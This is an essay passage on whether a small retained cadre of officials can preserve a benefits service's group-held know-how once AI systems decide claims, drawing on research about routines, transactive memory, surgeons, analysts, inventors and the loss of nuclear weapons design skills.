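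Officials facing redundancy have a reason to say that nobody could write down what they know. Lynch (2013) argues in *At the margins of tacit knowledge* that the line between tacit and explicit knowledge is ambiguous, and that people have exploited this ambiguity in labour conflicts and to protect professional autonomy. He concentrates on relational tacit knowledge, the kind that people could tell but don't. He suggests that sociologists study how people use the distinction in conflicts, instead of treating tacit knowledge as something that individuals and groups possess.

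His point applies to officials who say that their team's understanding would vanish if anyone split up the team. They might sincerely believe this and still be wrong. They would also benefit from leaving some useful information out of the manual. But a minister who has promised savings and the company selling the software would both like to hear that the files contain everything, or that 12 people are enough.

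Sincerity is not much help in deciding who is right, because people are poor at assessing their own unspoken judgement. Taber recalls that when Robert Millikan measured the charge on the electron, he threw out many runs of data without giving substantive reasons. His result was closer to the modern value than it would have been if he had kept them, so his instinct seems to have been sound. When scientists announced cold fusion, many laboratories reported replicating it, but most later withdrew their results. In both cases, only later work by other people showed whose judgement deserved trust.

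The best answer to the suspicion of self-interest is therefore to test what people can do. In the laser study that Thornton discusses in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, the scientists who tried to build the laser from written sources alone had every reason to succeed, but they failed. Before dismissing anyone, a ministry could run a similar test by giving capable outsiders the manual and a set of old claims whose outcomes on appeal are known, then comparing their decisions with those of experienced staff. If the outsiders did as well, that would count against the staff's claim.

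If they did worse, the ministry would know only that the manual was inadequate. Someone might still be able to write a better one, particularly if officials had kept things back. To learn whether a team knew more than its members, the ministry would need a different test, comparing people who had worked together with equally experienced people who had not.

### What "no member has it" can mean

The strongest version of the claim is that the service itself knows something beyond what its officials know. Neither Collins's argument nor the example of the referral threshold establishes this. A government can leave the question open, because it only needs to know whether claims will get the right decisions.

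A much weaker version of the claim, that no member knows everything the service knows, is true of any organisation with a division of labour. This is a reason for the government to choose its 12 people carefully, but it doesn't imply that every choice would fail.

A middle position is that some of the service's abilities exist only while certain people are working together and reacting to one another. This is compatible with Turner's objection, since he agrees that interaction keeps habits aligned, and it doesn't depend on Collins's view of where knowledge is located. If it is right, the cadre's job would be harder than a list of skills suggests. If the 12 came from 12 different specialisms, they would cover 30 percent of the 40 specialisms but only 66 of the 780 possible pairs, or about 8 percent. The specialisms in most pairs probably had little to do with each other, so a government that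 knew which pairs mattered could cover a much larger share of the important ones. But Turner's story about the silent head of department suggests that the government might not know which pairs those are.

The plan would fail if no small subset of the officials could reproduce what the 400 did, even at a reduced scale and with time to practise. Philosophy can't settle whether they could. An assessor and an investigator who had worked together for years might restore a sensible threshold within weeks if they had live claims to argue over. Or the threshold might have depended on dozens of people on each side, in which case any two of them would only reach a private arrangement of their own. The answer depends on how much the members' knowledge overlapped, how many of them had to be at work at once, and whether the retained officials would still get the complaints and returned files that had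 once corrected them.

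## How does a working group hold its know-how?

An office can depend on its members working together without having a mind of its own. One person's action may be the cue for the next person's. Colleagues may also rely on one another's memories, catch one another's mistakes, or know from long practice how to settle disputes between their professions. Researchers have described all four mechanisms, and each would cause a different problem for a few retained experts.

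One disputed claim in the invented benefits service involves all of them. A roofer with epilepsy applies for the benefit. A hospital doctor writes that the epilepsy is stable, but the roofer's family doctor writes that he has a seizure most weeks. A neighbour writes to the service to report seeing him up a ladder.

### Routines

The clerk who opens the roofer's application clips the neighbour's letter to the front of the file. The assessor takes any letter on the front as a sign that she should ring the family doctor before she decides. The manual mentions neither habit. The clerk started putting such letters at the front because assessors complained about finding them at the back, and he doesn't know what the assessors do with them.

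This is a small routine, a recurring pattern of action spread over several people who each know only part of it. In the chapter *Skills* and the one after it, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982) argued that organisations store their working knowledge mainly in routines or, in their phrase, "remember by doing".

On their account, every member has a repertoire of things he can do, and his job uses very little of it. A lathe operator may also be a good short-order cook, but nobody at the factory needs to know. Members learn from messages which of their abilities to use and when. A message can be an order, a hand signal, the time on a clock, an application form in the post or a half-finished product arriving at a member's station. He works out what it calls for and does his part, which usually sends a message to someone else. As long as this continues, nobody needs to understand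 anybody else's job or be able to describe the whole operation.

Nelson and Winter point out that a worker on the ground may be skilled at seeing when a crane's hook must come down and at signalling this to the operator, but the skill is useless unless the operator can read the signal. They accept that members' memories hold most of what an organisation knows, and that there is "substantial truth" in reducing its knowledge to theirs. But what one member knows works only in a setting that the others' knowledge provides. Turner, who thinks there are only individual habits, could agree with this. The retained assessor would still know what a letter on the front of a file means, but if no clerk put letters there, her habit would not help the roofer.

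Routines also need regular practice. A large organisation can do something very complicated because all its members practise their own parts at the same time. Maintaining many different routines that it seldom uses is much harder, because members have to remember rarely used skills and the meaning of rarely sent messages. The benefits service used to have about ten people practising each specialism daily. Twelve officials covering all 40 specialisms would each have to keep up three or four while AI systems decided the claims. They could hold drills, but Nelson and Winter consider drills expensive and inevitably worse practice than real work.

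When a firm opens a second plant, it can copy the first one job by job, with each newcomer learning from the person who already does that job. This lets the firm reproduce a system too complicated for anyone to understand as a whole, but it needs a working original. Nelson and Winter quote Polanyi's account of a new machine for blowing light bulbs that he saw in Hungary. It failed for a year to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine was working well in Germany. A government trying to rebuild its benefits service might be worse off than the Hungarians, because by then nobody anywhere would be running that service by hand.

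An office can survive ordinary staff turnover more easily than a mass departure. A replacement learns the job from whatever clues her predecessor left and from people in neighbouring jobs, although Nelson and Winter warn that those people may use the chance to redefine the job to suit themselves. If 388 people leave together, most of the people in neighbouring jobs leave too. Nelson and Winter argue largely from everyday examples and other people's studies of firms, so they can explain how an office might lose a routine but can't estimate how much a typical office would lose.

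### Transactive memory

The assessor does not know how to interpret the word "stable", but a colleague on the second floor, she knows, has dealt with that hospital for years. He tells her that its doctors use the word even for patients who have stopped treatment, which fits the family doctor's letter. She doesn't write this down, because she can always ask him again.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner analysed arrangements like this in *Transactive Memory* (1987), building on a 1985 chapter he wrote with two colleagues. Transactive memory is a group's shared sense of who knows what, which lets members rely on each other's knowledge. Wegner later compared it to a network of computers and distinguished three processes. In directory updating, members learn who knows what. In information allocation, they assign things to particular members to remember. In retrieval coordination, they plan how to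 find something from what they know about one another. So in the benefits service, people discover that the man on the second floor understands the hospital, send him its odd letters and ring him when they need an answer. He becomes more expert, and his colleagues no longer need to remember what he knows.

If the government keeps the assessor and lets her colleague go, she will still know that he was the person to ask, but he will no longer be there. If it keeps him instead, he will still know about the hospital, but his knowledge will go out of date because the people who used to bring him its letters will have left. Transactive memory could also lead a ministry to choose the wrong people to keep. It would look for officials with a reputation for having the answers, and some of them will have earned that reputation by knowing which colleagues to ask.

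Much of the early research was on close couples. Wegner and colleagues expected couples to remember less if an experimenter told them who should remember what, because the instructions would interfere with the division they already had. A ministry might do similar harm by assigning its 12 officials new roles.

Transactive memory is weak evidence that a group knows more than its members do, since one man knew the fact about the hospital all along. *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups* (2018), a review of research on couples and other groups, lists measuring genuine emergence among the main challenges for Wegner's theory. Emergence here would mean that a group remembers something its members' separate memories cannot account for. The government would lose the answer about the hospital whether or not anyone found a way to measure emergence.

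### Coordinated attention

The assessor now rings an investigator in the fraud team about the ladder. She has read the file to find out what the roofer can physically do, and he reads it for signs of undeclared work. As she summarises the medical evidence, he notices that the neighbour saw the roofer up the ladder two weeks before the first seizure. Both dates were in the file, but neither official had a reason to compare them.

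Navy navigation teams catch mistakes in a similar way, according to *Learning from Error*, which Seifert and Hutchins based on observations aboard several ships. On the open sea, one person usually works out the ship's position alone. Near a port, the work can be too much for one person, so a team takes over. Observers on either side of the ship sight landmarks and read off their bearings, or compass directions, as three digits. Another member records the figures and repeats them aloud, and a plotter draws a line on the chart for each bearing. Two lines would fix the position, but the team always uses three. The lines form a small triangle, and a bad bearing makes it bigger.

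An observer can report a bearing as three digits without thinking about where it points, but the plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction and so notices errors that observers miss. Seifert and Hutchins found that the teams made surprisingly many errors but caught and corrected virtually all of them, so few showed in the finished positions. A ministry that looked only at final decisions could similarly underestimate its officials, because it would not see the mistakes that colleagues had caught.

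According to Seifert and Hutchins, to catch an error a person needs access to the work, knowledge of how it should go, spare attention and a suitable perspective. A retained official would have the knowledge, but she could overhear a colleague's mistake only if colleagues were still doing the work near her.

A lone navigator at sea knows how to do the whole job, and a team takes over near land because one person could not keep up. A few retained experts might likewise preserve a method but be unable to work at the pace the public needs. Navy careers also spread knowledge across the team. Novices start by taking bearings and later move up to plotting, so whoever catches an error has usually done the job in which it was made. A ministry could look for officials who had worked their way through several departments. Length of service alone would be a poor guide, because someone can serve for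 decades without seeing other parts of the work. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins recalls a chief boiler technician who, in 21 years on Navy ships, had never been on deck when one entered or left port.

Hutchins also watched a team reorganise itself after a breakdown disabled important navigational equipment as the ship was entering harbour. In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) reports that the new division of labour arose partly because each member adjusted to the demands in front of him, without thinking about the whole arrangement. He concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did. Button, who admires his fieldwork, objects to extending cognitive science to social life in this way. Whoever is right, the members were using an arrangement that none of them could yet have described in a handover note. This suggests that people rebuilding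 lost know-how can develop a new way of working together even if nobody has preserved the old one. But the crew already knew navigation, and mistakes showed up on the chart within minutes.

In *Collective Mind in Organizations*, Weick and Roberts (1993) drew a more general account from flight operations on aircraft carriers. In their account, each person acts (contribution), keeps in mind how everyone's actions connect (representation), and fits their own actions into the whole (subordination). Weick and Roberts argue that errors become rarer as people do these things with more heed, or careful attention. A crew could therefore become less safe even if every member could still do their own job. Weick and Roberts define collective mind as a pattern in people's actions, which implies that it lasts only while people are acting.

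Such a pattern can outlive the people who take part in it. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) studied aircraft carriers whose crews changed so fast that one junior officer said it was time to move on once you had learned 90 percent of your job. A part of the study reprinted in Remembered Sky's *Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea* gives much of the credit for continuity to chief petty officers, many of whom have served for years in one specialty and move among similar ships. Other officers bring experience from other carriers, and training on board never stops. Only a major refit breaks the continuity. The chiefs resemble a retained cadre, and their record is a good argument for having one. But they keep moving between working ships, whereas retained benefits officials would have no similar service to move to where people still decided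 claims.

Weick's study of Mann Gulch, a 1949 wildfire in Montana that killed 13 firefighters, gives another reason for optimism. He argues that if people know a group's whole system of roles, each of them can reconstitute the group and do a credible version of any vacant job. This is plausible for a small crew, but in a service with 40 specialisms, an official might do the jobs closest to hers credibly and know little about the rest.

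### Transactional knowledge

The assessor is ready to pay the roofer's claim, but the investigator wants to visit him first, in case he has gone back to work. The official who deals with the courts says no judge will uphold a refusal if the only evidence against him dates from before his illness. The three agree to pay him for six months and to visit during that time, though none of them has adopted another's way of thinking.

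In 2007 the sociologist Benjamin Sims described similar dealings at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Designers there work on the physics of how a weapon explodes, while engineers turn the design into an object that factories can build and the armed forces can store. According to Sims, these specialties never merged. Designers and engineers had to compromise, and they learned how by working together. Sims called this tacit skill transactional knowledge. It differs from transactive memory, despite the similar name. The assessor and the investigator already know what each can tell the other, but they need a way to proceed when their standards conflict.

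Nelson and Winter describe a related idea, which they call a truce. Members of an organisation have conflicting interests, and a settled routine also establishes, for the time being, what each side will put up with. Nobody fully spells out the terms. People learn them from past incidents, and may avoid even a sensible change if a colleague could take it as a provocation. In the benefits service, for example, investigators might tolerate a certain number of weak referrals as long as assessors do not complain when files come back.

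If Sims is right, experts from one profession cannot preserve all of a working group's know-how, however good they are. A cadre of 12 assessors would know a great deal about medical evidence but only one side of each compromise. They might pay too freely because nobody would be arguing for a visit. They might also try to allow for what an investigator would have said and get it wrong. A mixed cadre should do better, especially if its members had dealt with one another before.

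Transactional knowledge does seem easier to take elsewhere than a routine. An assessor who has bargained with a dozen investigators has probably learned something about investigators in general that she could use with a new one. Sims also wrote about an unusual laboratory, and a service whose professions seldom disagreed would have less of this skill to lose.

### What a record could keep

Officials could probably write down more of this than they expect. Nelson and Winter note that people can put a remarkable amount into words when a great deal depends on it. In occasional emergencies, for example, someone on the radio has talked a person who couldn't fly through landing a small plane, though Nelson and Winter would rather not rely on this.

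A list of who knows what is easy to make, but it is useless once the people on it have gone. The service would have to interview them before they left and record their answers, such as what the hospital means by "stable", and those answers would then start to go out of date.

A flow chart could capture the sequence of a routine, including the position of the letter on the front of the file, if somebody noticed that the position mattered. Nelson and Winter see blueprints for a routine that is already running mainly as a way to find out what has gone wrong when it breaks down. A truce is harder to record, because a manager who wrote down how many weak referrals the investigators would tolerate might well end their tolerance.

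Compromises are better recorded. A new official who read through old disputes, as a lawyer reads precedents, would learn that the service often paid for six months and then reviewed the claim, but not what people had offered and withdrawn on the telephone.

When a group stops performing a routine, each member still remembers her part for a while. Habits of compromise also last for a time in the people who have them. Much less remains of the group's coordinated attention. A service can write down arrangements that encourage it, such as asking for a third source of evidence or seating two professions in one room. Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing bearing observers the full compass circle so that the observers think about direction and catch more of their own errors, though they warn that expectations might then influence the readings. But if the assessor never rings the investigator, probably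 nobody will notice that the roofer was up the ladder before he fell ill, even if both officials are still employed.

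## What do experiments show when groups are broken up?

Suppose the government kept the assessor and the investigator, let most of their colleagues go, and then noticed that both were making worse decisions. The cause might be the loss of their colleagues, but it might also be the loss of the old case files, or of the standing that once made doctors ring them back the same day. Or the two might never have been as good as their reputations. Only the loss of their colleagues would suggest that the service had group-held know-how.

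Ideally, a researcher would separate these explanations by breaking up randomly chosen offices, leaving their equipment and files in place, and comparing them with offices that stayed together. Nobody is likely to do that to a working benefits service, but psychologists have run a similar experiment with students building radios, and economists have studied surgeons, financial analysts and inventors whose working lives came fairly close to such an experiment.

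### Building radios with familiar partners

In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble a radio, either in groups or alone. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and then build a radio in a group of three. Those who had trained in a group kept the same partners, while those who had trained alone joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

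Everyone had the same task, so differences in equipment can't explain the result. Nor can status or the choice of who leaves, because the participants had no positions to lose and the experimenters decided how each of them trained. The comparison also avoids a common trap. Three people usually remember more than one, even if they are strangers. If each of them remembers half of the steps, and which half is a matter of chance, the probability that at least one of them remembers any given step is

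1 − (1/2)³ = 0.875

A group might recall 87.5 percent of a procedure just by pooling what its members knew, even if no member knew more than half of it. Liang and colleagues compared groups of three with other groups of three, which had the same chance to pool their knowledge.

They concluded from videotapes of the groups at work that training together helped mainly because members developed transactive memory. To test whether it also taught people something general about working in groups, Moreland and Argote, with Ranjani Krishnan, ran a follow-up in which some people trained in one group and then built their radios in another. The reshuffled groups did no better than groups whose members had trained alone. The advantage came from knowing particular partners and did not carry over to new ones.

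A ministry that picked the best official from each of 12 departments would create something like a reshuffled group. The 12 might all be excellent and have years of experience in teams, but have rarely worked with one another. However, the radio builders gained their advantage in a training session, so a new group could presumably gain it about as fast. Officials handling disputed medical claims would have much more to learn about one another, and a radio experiment can't show how long that would take.

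Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that later laboratory and workplace studies have consistently found that groups with better transactive memory perform better. The workplace studies are harder to interpret because a group that does well may stay together longer, and its members may get to know each other better as a result.

### Keeping some members and replacing others

The reshuffled radio builders had lost all their partners, whereas members of a cadre would still have a few. In 2007, Kyle Lewis and colleagues published experiments on groups that kept some members and replaced others. These groups tended to go on using the division of labour that the original members had worked out, though it no longer suited the people in the group, and this hurt their performance.

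The same mistake could happen in the benefits service. Suppose the government rebuilt it around the assessor and put a new recruit at her second-floor colleague's desk. The assessor might keep sending that desk the letters from the difficult hospital, and the recruit might assume that the assessor had already checked them.

Preventing the problem took little effort in the experiments. The groups avoided it when Lewis and colleagues asked the old members, before they started work, to think about what the group collectively knew. A cadre could do the same by going through the old arrangements and asking which had depended on people who had left.

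This is the closest laboratory design to a retained cadre, but the experimenters filled the vacancies. A government that lets 388 people go and keeps 12 does not fill them, at least until it decides to rebuild. That case matters most here, and it has the least evidence. Bedwell (2019), in *Adaptive Team Performance*, points out that organisations often lose team members without replacing them, for example when they downsize, yet researchers know little about how this affects a team's performance.

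Changes in membership can also help. Arrow and McGrath (1993), in *Membership Matters*, followed 22 groups of three to five people over time. Groups performed better when they received a temporary guest or when their membership changed on its own, for example through absences. Perhaps a guest makes people explain habits they never otherwise examine. A group also learns from an absence which jobs only one person can do, while it can still ask her about them. That would be a reason to rotate officials through one another's jobs before the cuts, but it is weak evidence about what happens when nearly everyone leaves for good.

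### Surgeons who work at two hospitals

A heart surgeon who operates at two hospitals has the same manual skill and training at both, but the anaesthetists, nurses and technicians usually work at only one. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, used this to measure how much of a surgeon's performance carries over from one hospital to another. They had records of every coronary bypass operation in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 in all, performed by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30 percent of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital.

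Surgeons who operate more often tend to lose fewer patients. Huckman and Pisano divided each surgeon's operations in the previous quarter into those at the same hospital and those elsewhere. They allowed for how ill each patient was, and for the recent death rates of the surgeon and the hospital. In simplified form, their estimate was

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −0.0106 × H − 0.0003 × E + other factors

where p is the probability that the patient dies in hospital, H is the number of recent operations at the same hospital and E is the number elsewhere. If experience travelled perfectly, the two coefficients would be the same. Instead, about 18 more operations at the same hospital went with a fall in the predicted risk of death from 1.80 to 1.47 percent, while ten more at other hospitals made almost no difference.

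Individual cases can look more dramatic. In 1995, one surgeon lost 1 of 143 patients (0.7 percent) at one hospital and 5 of 74 (6.8 percent) at another. Huckman and Pisano chose this surgeon because the contrast was so stark, but with so few deaths, chance could account for much of it. The gap narrowed but didn't disappear when they allowed for how ill the patients were.

Since the same surgeons worked at both hospitals in the same period, the result does not depend on comparing good surgeons with bad ones. Status is harder to rule out, because a surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business may be able to demand its best nurses. To test this, Huckman and Pisano added each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations to the model. The benefit of 18 more operations at that hospital fell from 0.33 to 0.26 percentage points, and the difference between that benefit and the benefit of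 operations elsewhere became statistically weak. Surgeons' influence may therefore explain part of the effect.

They also couldn't tell what the surgeon had become familiar with. In the abstract of the version they published in 2006, quoted by Healthcare Economist (2009), they report preliminary evidence that familiarity with the hospital's "assets" was responsible. Those assets could be colleagues, routines or equipment. A surgeon who has to look for the right clamp in a new theatre lacks familiarity with the room rather than knowledge held by a group.

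Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, came closer to isolating the effect of working with familiar colleagues. The study used claims from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people, to examine two heart procedures. For each patient, Chen measured how much the doctor who performed the procedure had previously worked with the doctors who provided the rest of the patient's hospital care. An increase of one standard deviation in this shared experience reduced deaths within 30 days by 10 to 14 percent, and patients also used fewer medical resources. This measure tracks working relationships more closely than a count of operations does, because two doctors can each know a hospital well without having worked together.

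By Huckman and Pisano's rough calculation, a surgeon who moved from a 60/40 split between two hospitals to working at only one would lower a typical death rate of 3.00 percent to 2.68 percent. For a surgeon who started with a 90/10 split, the rate would fall to 2.92 percent. These differences are important for patients, but nearly all of what kept patients alive was available at either hospital. The surgeon also had a complete surgical team at both, whereas a retained official might find that nobody was doing the jobs next to hers.

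### Analysts who change banks

Security analysts study companies and advise investors on their shares. Rival banks compete to hire the best analysts, known as stars. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) examines whether stars performed as well after changing employers. An earlier version of the paper, by Groysberg and Nanda (2004), describes the data as a panel of research analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996.

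On average, the performance of stars who changed employers fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The decline was greatest among those who moved alone and those who joined a bank with weaker capabilities. Stars who moved between equally capable banks performed worse for two years. Those who moved with teammates, or to a more capable bank, showed no significant decline.

This evidence separates the effect of colleagues from the effect of the employer better than the surgery study does. Analysts who moved with their teams kept up their performance even though they lost the old bank's databases, sales force and reputation. But moving to a more capable bank also seems to have made up for lost colleagues, so the resources around an analyst matter too.

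However, the analysts chose to leave, and they or their new employers chose who came with them. A bank that hires a whole team may also invest more in that team than a bank that hires one person invests in its recruit. Some stars may have changed jobs just after an unusually lucky year, in which case their performance would have dropped wherever they worked. Luck alone would not explain why those who moved with teammates kept up their performance, unless they had been less lucky before they moved.

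A bankruptcy forces out people who might have preferred to stay. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, studied American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Afterwards, inventors who had depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents. But inventors who had collaborated were likely to move to a new firm together, and those who did became more productive.

Both studies suggest that a ministry should consider keeping teams instead of selecting individuals. It might do better to keep an assessor, an investigator and an appeals officer who have argued with one another for years than to keep the most admired member of each profession. This would narrow coverage, since 12 officials in four such teams would come from far fewer than 12 parts of the service.

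### Inventors whose collaborators die

An early death ends a collaboration that neither partner chose to leave. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, combined American patent and tax records from 1996 to 2012 and identified 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor who was born in the same year and had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches.

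The two groups' earnings and patents followed similar paths before the deaths and gradually diverged afterward. After eight years, the survivors earned 4 percent (about $7,000 a year) less than they otherwise would have. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down by 15 percent. Part of the delay occurred because inventions already under way continue to produce patents for a while.

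Jaravel and colleagues checked whether the deaths had mainly disrupted the firms. If so, other inventors at the same firms should have suffered too, but those who had never patented with the person who died did no worse, and even produced slightly more patents. The effect also persisted when one partner worked at a university and the other at a company, so it did not require a shared employer or laboratory.

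The partner's seniority mattered. Survivors lost most when the partner who died had been a high earner, and had no statistically detectable loss when that partner had been in a lower earnings bracket than their own. Some survivors had probably lost a patron as well as a partner. But survivors also lost when both had been in the same bracket, so losing a more senior partner can't be the whole explanation.

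The loss was also greater when the two had made a larger share of the survivor's patents together, and when their partnership had lasted longer. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that people become better at working with one another through experience, and that the pattern does not fit the idea that some pairs suit each other from the start. A new team can build up that experience again, but the survivors had still not caught up after eight years. Inventors may need most of a career to develop the familiarity that radio builders acquired in a training session.

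The survivors' total output of patents fell by about 9 percent on average, but the patents they made without the person who had died fell by only about 3 percent. This is the most useful comparison for a cadre because it shows that the survivors remained nearly as good at their other projects. Most of the loss came from joint inventions that were never made and that the survivors didn't replace with work of their own.

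A death removes both a relationship and everything the dead person knew, and the effects of the two losses are difficult to separate completely. The loss mattered more when collaborators were close, which suggests that the relationship mattered, but survivors also used the private knowledge of close collaborators most. This ambiguity hardly affects predictions of how a cadre would perform, because its members would also lose both. But it matters a great deal for deciding whether the service had group-held know-how, because if the survivors only missed what their partners knew, a government could in principle preserve the know-how by keeping both partners.

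### When turnover does little harm

A good manual can also protect an organisation when staff leave. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, analysed 48 months of data from the American stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with more turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. But more turnover did no harm at stores where managers insisted on the prescribed procedures.

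The obvious explanation is that newcomers at the strict stores could learn the job from the rules, while those at the lax stores had to learn it from colleagues who kept leaving. Strict managers may also have been better in other ways, so the procedures might have helped less than they seem to have. Ton and Huckman limit the lesson to settings where performance depends on repeating known tasks. Much of the intake work in the benefits service fits that description, but deciding what to do about the roofer and the ladder does not.

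Wynen, Van Dooren and colleagues (2019), in *Linking turnover to organizational performance*, found that across 30 divisions of a single agency, some turnover was associated with better performance on tasks with many prescribed rules, but beyond a certain point, more turnover was associated with worse performance. Rules may help an organisation absorb a small, steady flow of newcomers but not help it survive a mass departure. Losing 97 percent of the staff would be far outside what either study examined.

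Turnover might not have caused the average harm in the retail stores, because a badly run store will both lose staff and sell less. Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov (2021) tested this with a randomised trial at another large retail chain. The chief executive asked the managers of some stores to do what they could to stop people from quitting. The quit rate fell by between a fifth and a quarter for nine months, but sales did not change. However, the managers had also spent more time on their staff and less on customers, which may have cancelled out any benefit from keeping experienced people. The trial therefore leaves open whether the departures had been harmful.

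Organisations can also store know-how in their equipment and the layout of their work. Dennis Epple, Linda Argote and Kenneth Murphy studied a truck plant that went from one shift to two. Much of what the plant had learned with one shift carried over quickly to both, although the second shift brought in new workers. These workers used the same assembly line, which earlier workers had spent a long time adjusting, but they also had experienced colleagues in the same building, so the carry-over can't be attributed to the equipment alone.

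For the benefits service, the equivalent of the assembly line would be its forms, case files and software. If the government kept these in working order, new officials could start from a better position than the first generation did. But a form designed for an AI system may lack the boxes that prompted human assessors to ask the right questions. Preserving the old tools would therefore be a separate task from preserving the people, and easy to forget while the new system works.

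### How much depended on the group?

The studies measure different outcomes, such as deaths and patents, so their percentages are not comparable. The studies still give a sense of how much worse skilled people do without familiar colleagues.

| Setting | What changed | Effect on performance | What else could explain part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio assembly (Liang and colleagues) | New partners instead of those from training | Less recall and worse radios | Very little, but the task was short and simple |
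| Bypass surgery (Huckman and Pisano) | Working at one hospital instead of splitting time | About 3 to 11 percent fewer deaths | Equipment, routines and the surgeon's influence |
| Heart procedures (Chen) | One standard deviation more shared experience | 10 to 14 percent fewer deaths within 30 days | Other differences between doctors who often work together |
| Financial analysis (Groysberg and colleagues) | Changing banks alone instead of with teammates | A decline of at least five years, against none that was significant | Who chose to move, and what the new bank offered |
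| Invention (Jaravel and colleagues) | Death of one collaborator | About 9 percent fewer patents; earnings 4 percent lower after eight years | The dead partner's own knowledge and seniority |
| Retail (Ton and Huckman) | Higher turnover | No harm at stores that enforced procedures, pronounced harm at others | Better management at the stricter stores |

In the field studies that measured it, the effect of breaking up a group is mostly about a tenth. That is enough to reject the view that individuals can take all their know-how with them, but far too small to support the view that experts are helpless without their group. The government could reasonably regard a retained assessor as good value even if she lost a tenth of her effectiveness.

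But these people lost one partner or changed one workplace, while a member of the cadre would lose almost everyone at once. If each lost collaborator reduced what remained by 9 percent, losing ten would leave 0.91¹⁰, or about 39 percent. The true figure could be higher, because some collaborators do similar things for a person and the remaining ones can fill in. It could also be lower, because once the last investigator leaves, nobody can provide what any of them could have. The inventors' experience suggests that the loss depends heavily on who leaves. They suffered for years after losing a close partner, but not at all after losing a colleague they had never worked with. Of the 388 officials who left the benefits service, perhaps a dozen had worked closely with the assessor, and hardly anyone outside her corridor could have named them.

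All these figures also describe how well the remaining people do their own work, and leave out what the departed knew how to do. An inventor whose partner dies may still produce nine-tenths of her former output, but no one expects her to produce her partner's patents as well. The government would expect 12 officials to cover 40 specialisms, and for those that none of them had ever practised, the loss of know-how could be almost total.

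## What could veterans restore when a real organisation had lost a skill?

Economists have studied surgeons, analysts and inventors who lost a few colleagues while the rest of their profession carried on. A government that automated a benefits service would instead stop the human work altogether, and might want it back ten years later. Few organisations have been through anything similar, and none did it as an experiment, so it is hard to separate the effects of missing know-how from those of money shortages, political deadlines and poor management. In each case it helps to ask who was left, what they could supply, and what people had to relearn.

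### Uninventing nuclear weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented because designers rely on tacit knowledge, which they pass on in person, as well as on textbook physics. If design work stopped for a couple of generations, the textbooks would survive, but the last designers would die without successors. A country that wanted the weapons again would then have to reinvent much of what those designers had known.

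The article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and retired staff of the two American design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. One interviewee estimated that the country had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80 around 1976, while another counted roughly 70. A newcomer who already knew the relevant physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but could not, because the subject was "too dynamic".

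Training times like these limit how long a cadre can wait before it starts teaching. If a skill takes ten years to learn and the youngest veterans will retire in 15, a government must hire beginners within five years to pass on the whole skill. People can probably learn to assess benefit claims faster, which would allow a longer wait, but there would still be a deadline. A ministry whose AI systems were working well would see no urgent need to hire.

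The designers also depended on one another's judgement. Younger ones took their results to colleagues who had seen many tests, and no design went into production without extensive review by other designers. Factory workers relied on designers to decide such things as whether a slight scratch on a component mattered, and designers at Livermore were answering 150 to 200 such questions a month for each weapon system. Factory workers, in turn, filled gaps in the specifications, which were never complete enough for anyone to reproduce a weapon exactly.

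MacKenzie and Spinardi were cautious about this testimony because some of it came from a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests, and designers whose jobs were under threat had a reason to call themselves irreplaceable. So MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how well earlier weapons programmes had managed with documents alone.

### Documents, veterans and newcomers

The first American nuclear weapons programme had no veterans, and its founders badly underestimated the work. In 1942 its future scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of design. Less than three years after it was first planned, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was practical work that the physicists had assumed would be simple.

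The Soviet programme had a detailed description of an American bomb, supplied by Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, but no veterans of the American project. The Soviet team decided to copy the bomb and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken, even though, as MacKenzie and Spinardi note, Stalin gave the work enormous priority. According to the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, the documents hardly reduced the amount of experimental work, but they did give the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

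Britain also had several scientists who were veterans of Los Alamos, and they too began by trying to copy the American bomb. They took five years, from 1947 to a weapon test in 1952. Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that the result also differed significantly from the original.

Britain took longer with experienced people than the Soviet Union did with only papers, but this is weak evidence against retaining a cadre. Both countries had to build factories as well as recover skills, and Stalin's backing may have mattered more than anything the British veterans knew. Those veterans had also been a small part of a very large organisation, and nobody can say how long Britain would have taken without them.

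Where a skill is more compact, one experienced person can make a large difference. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes how the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms, spread. Its inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers on it, but other laboratories often could not build one until they had access to one of his students. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate. The graduate, like the Moscow physicist who taught the Glasgow group to measure sapphire, came from a place where people were still doing the work.

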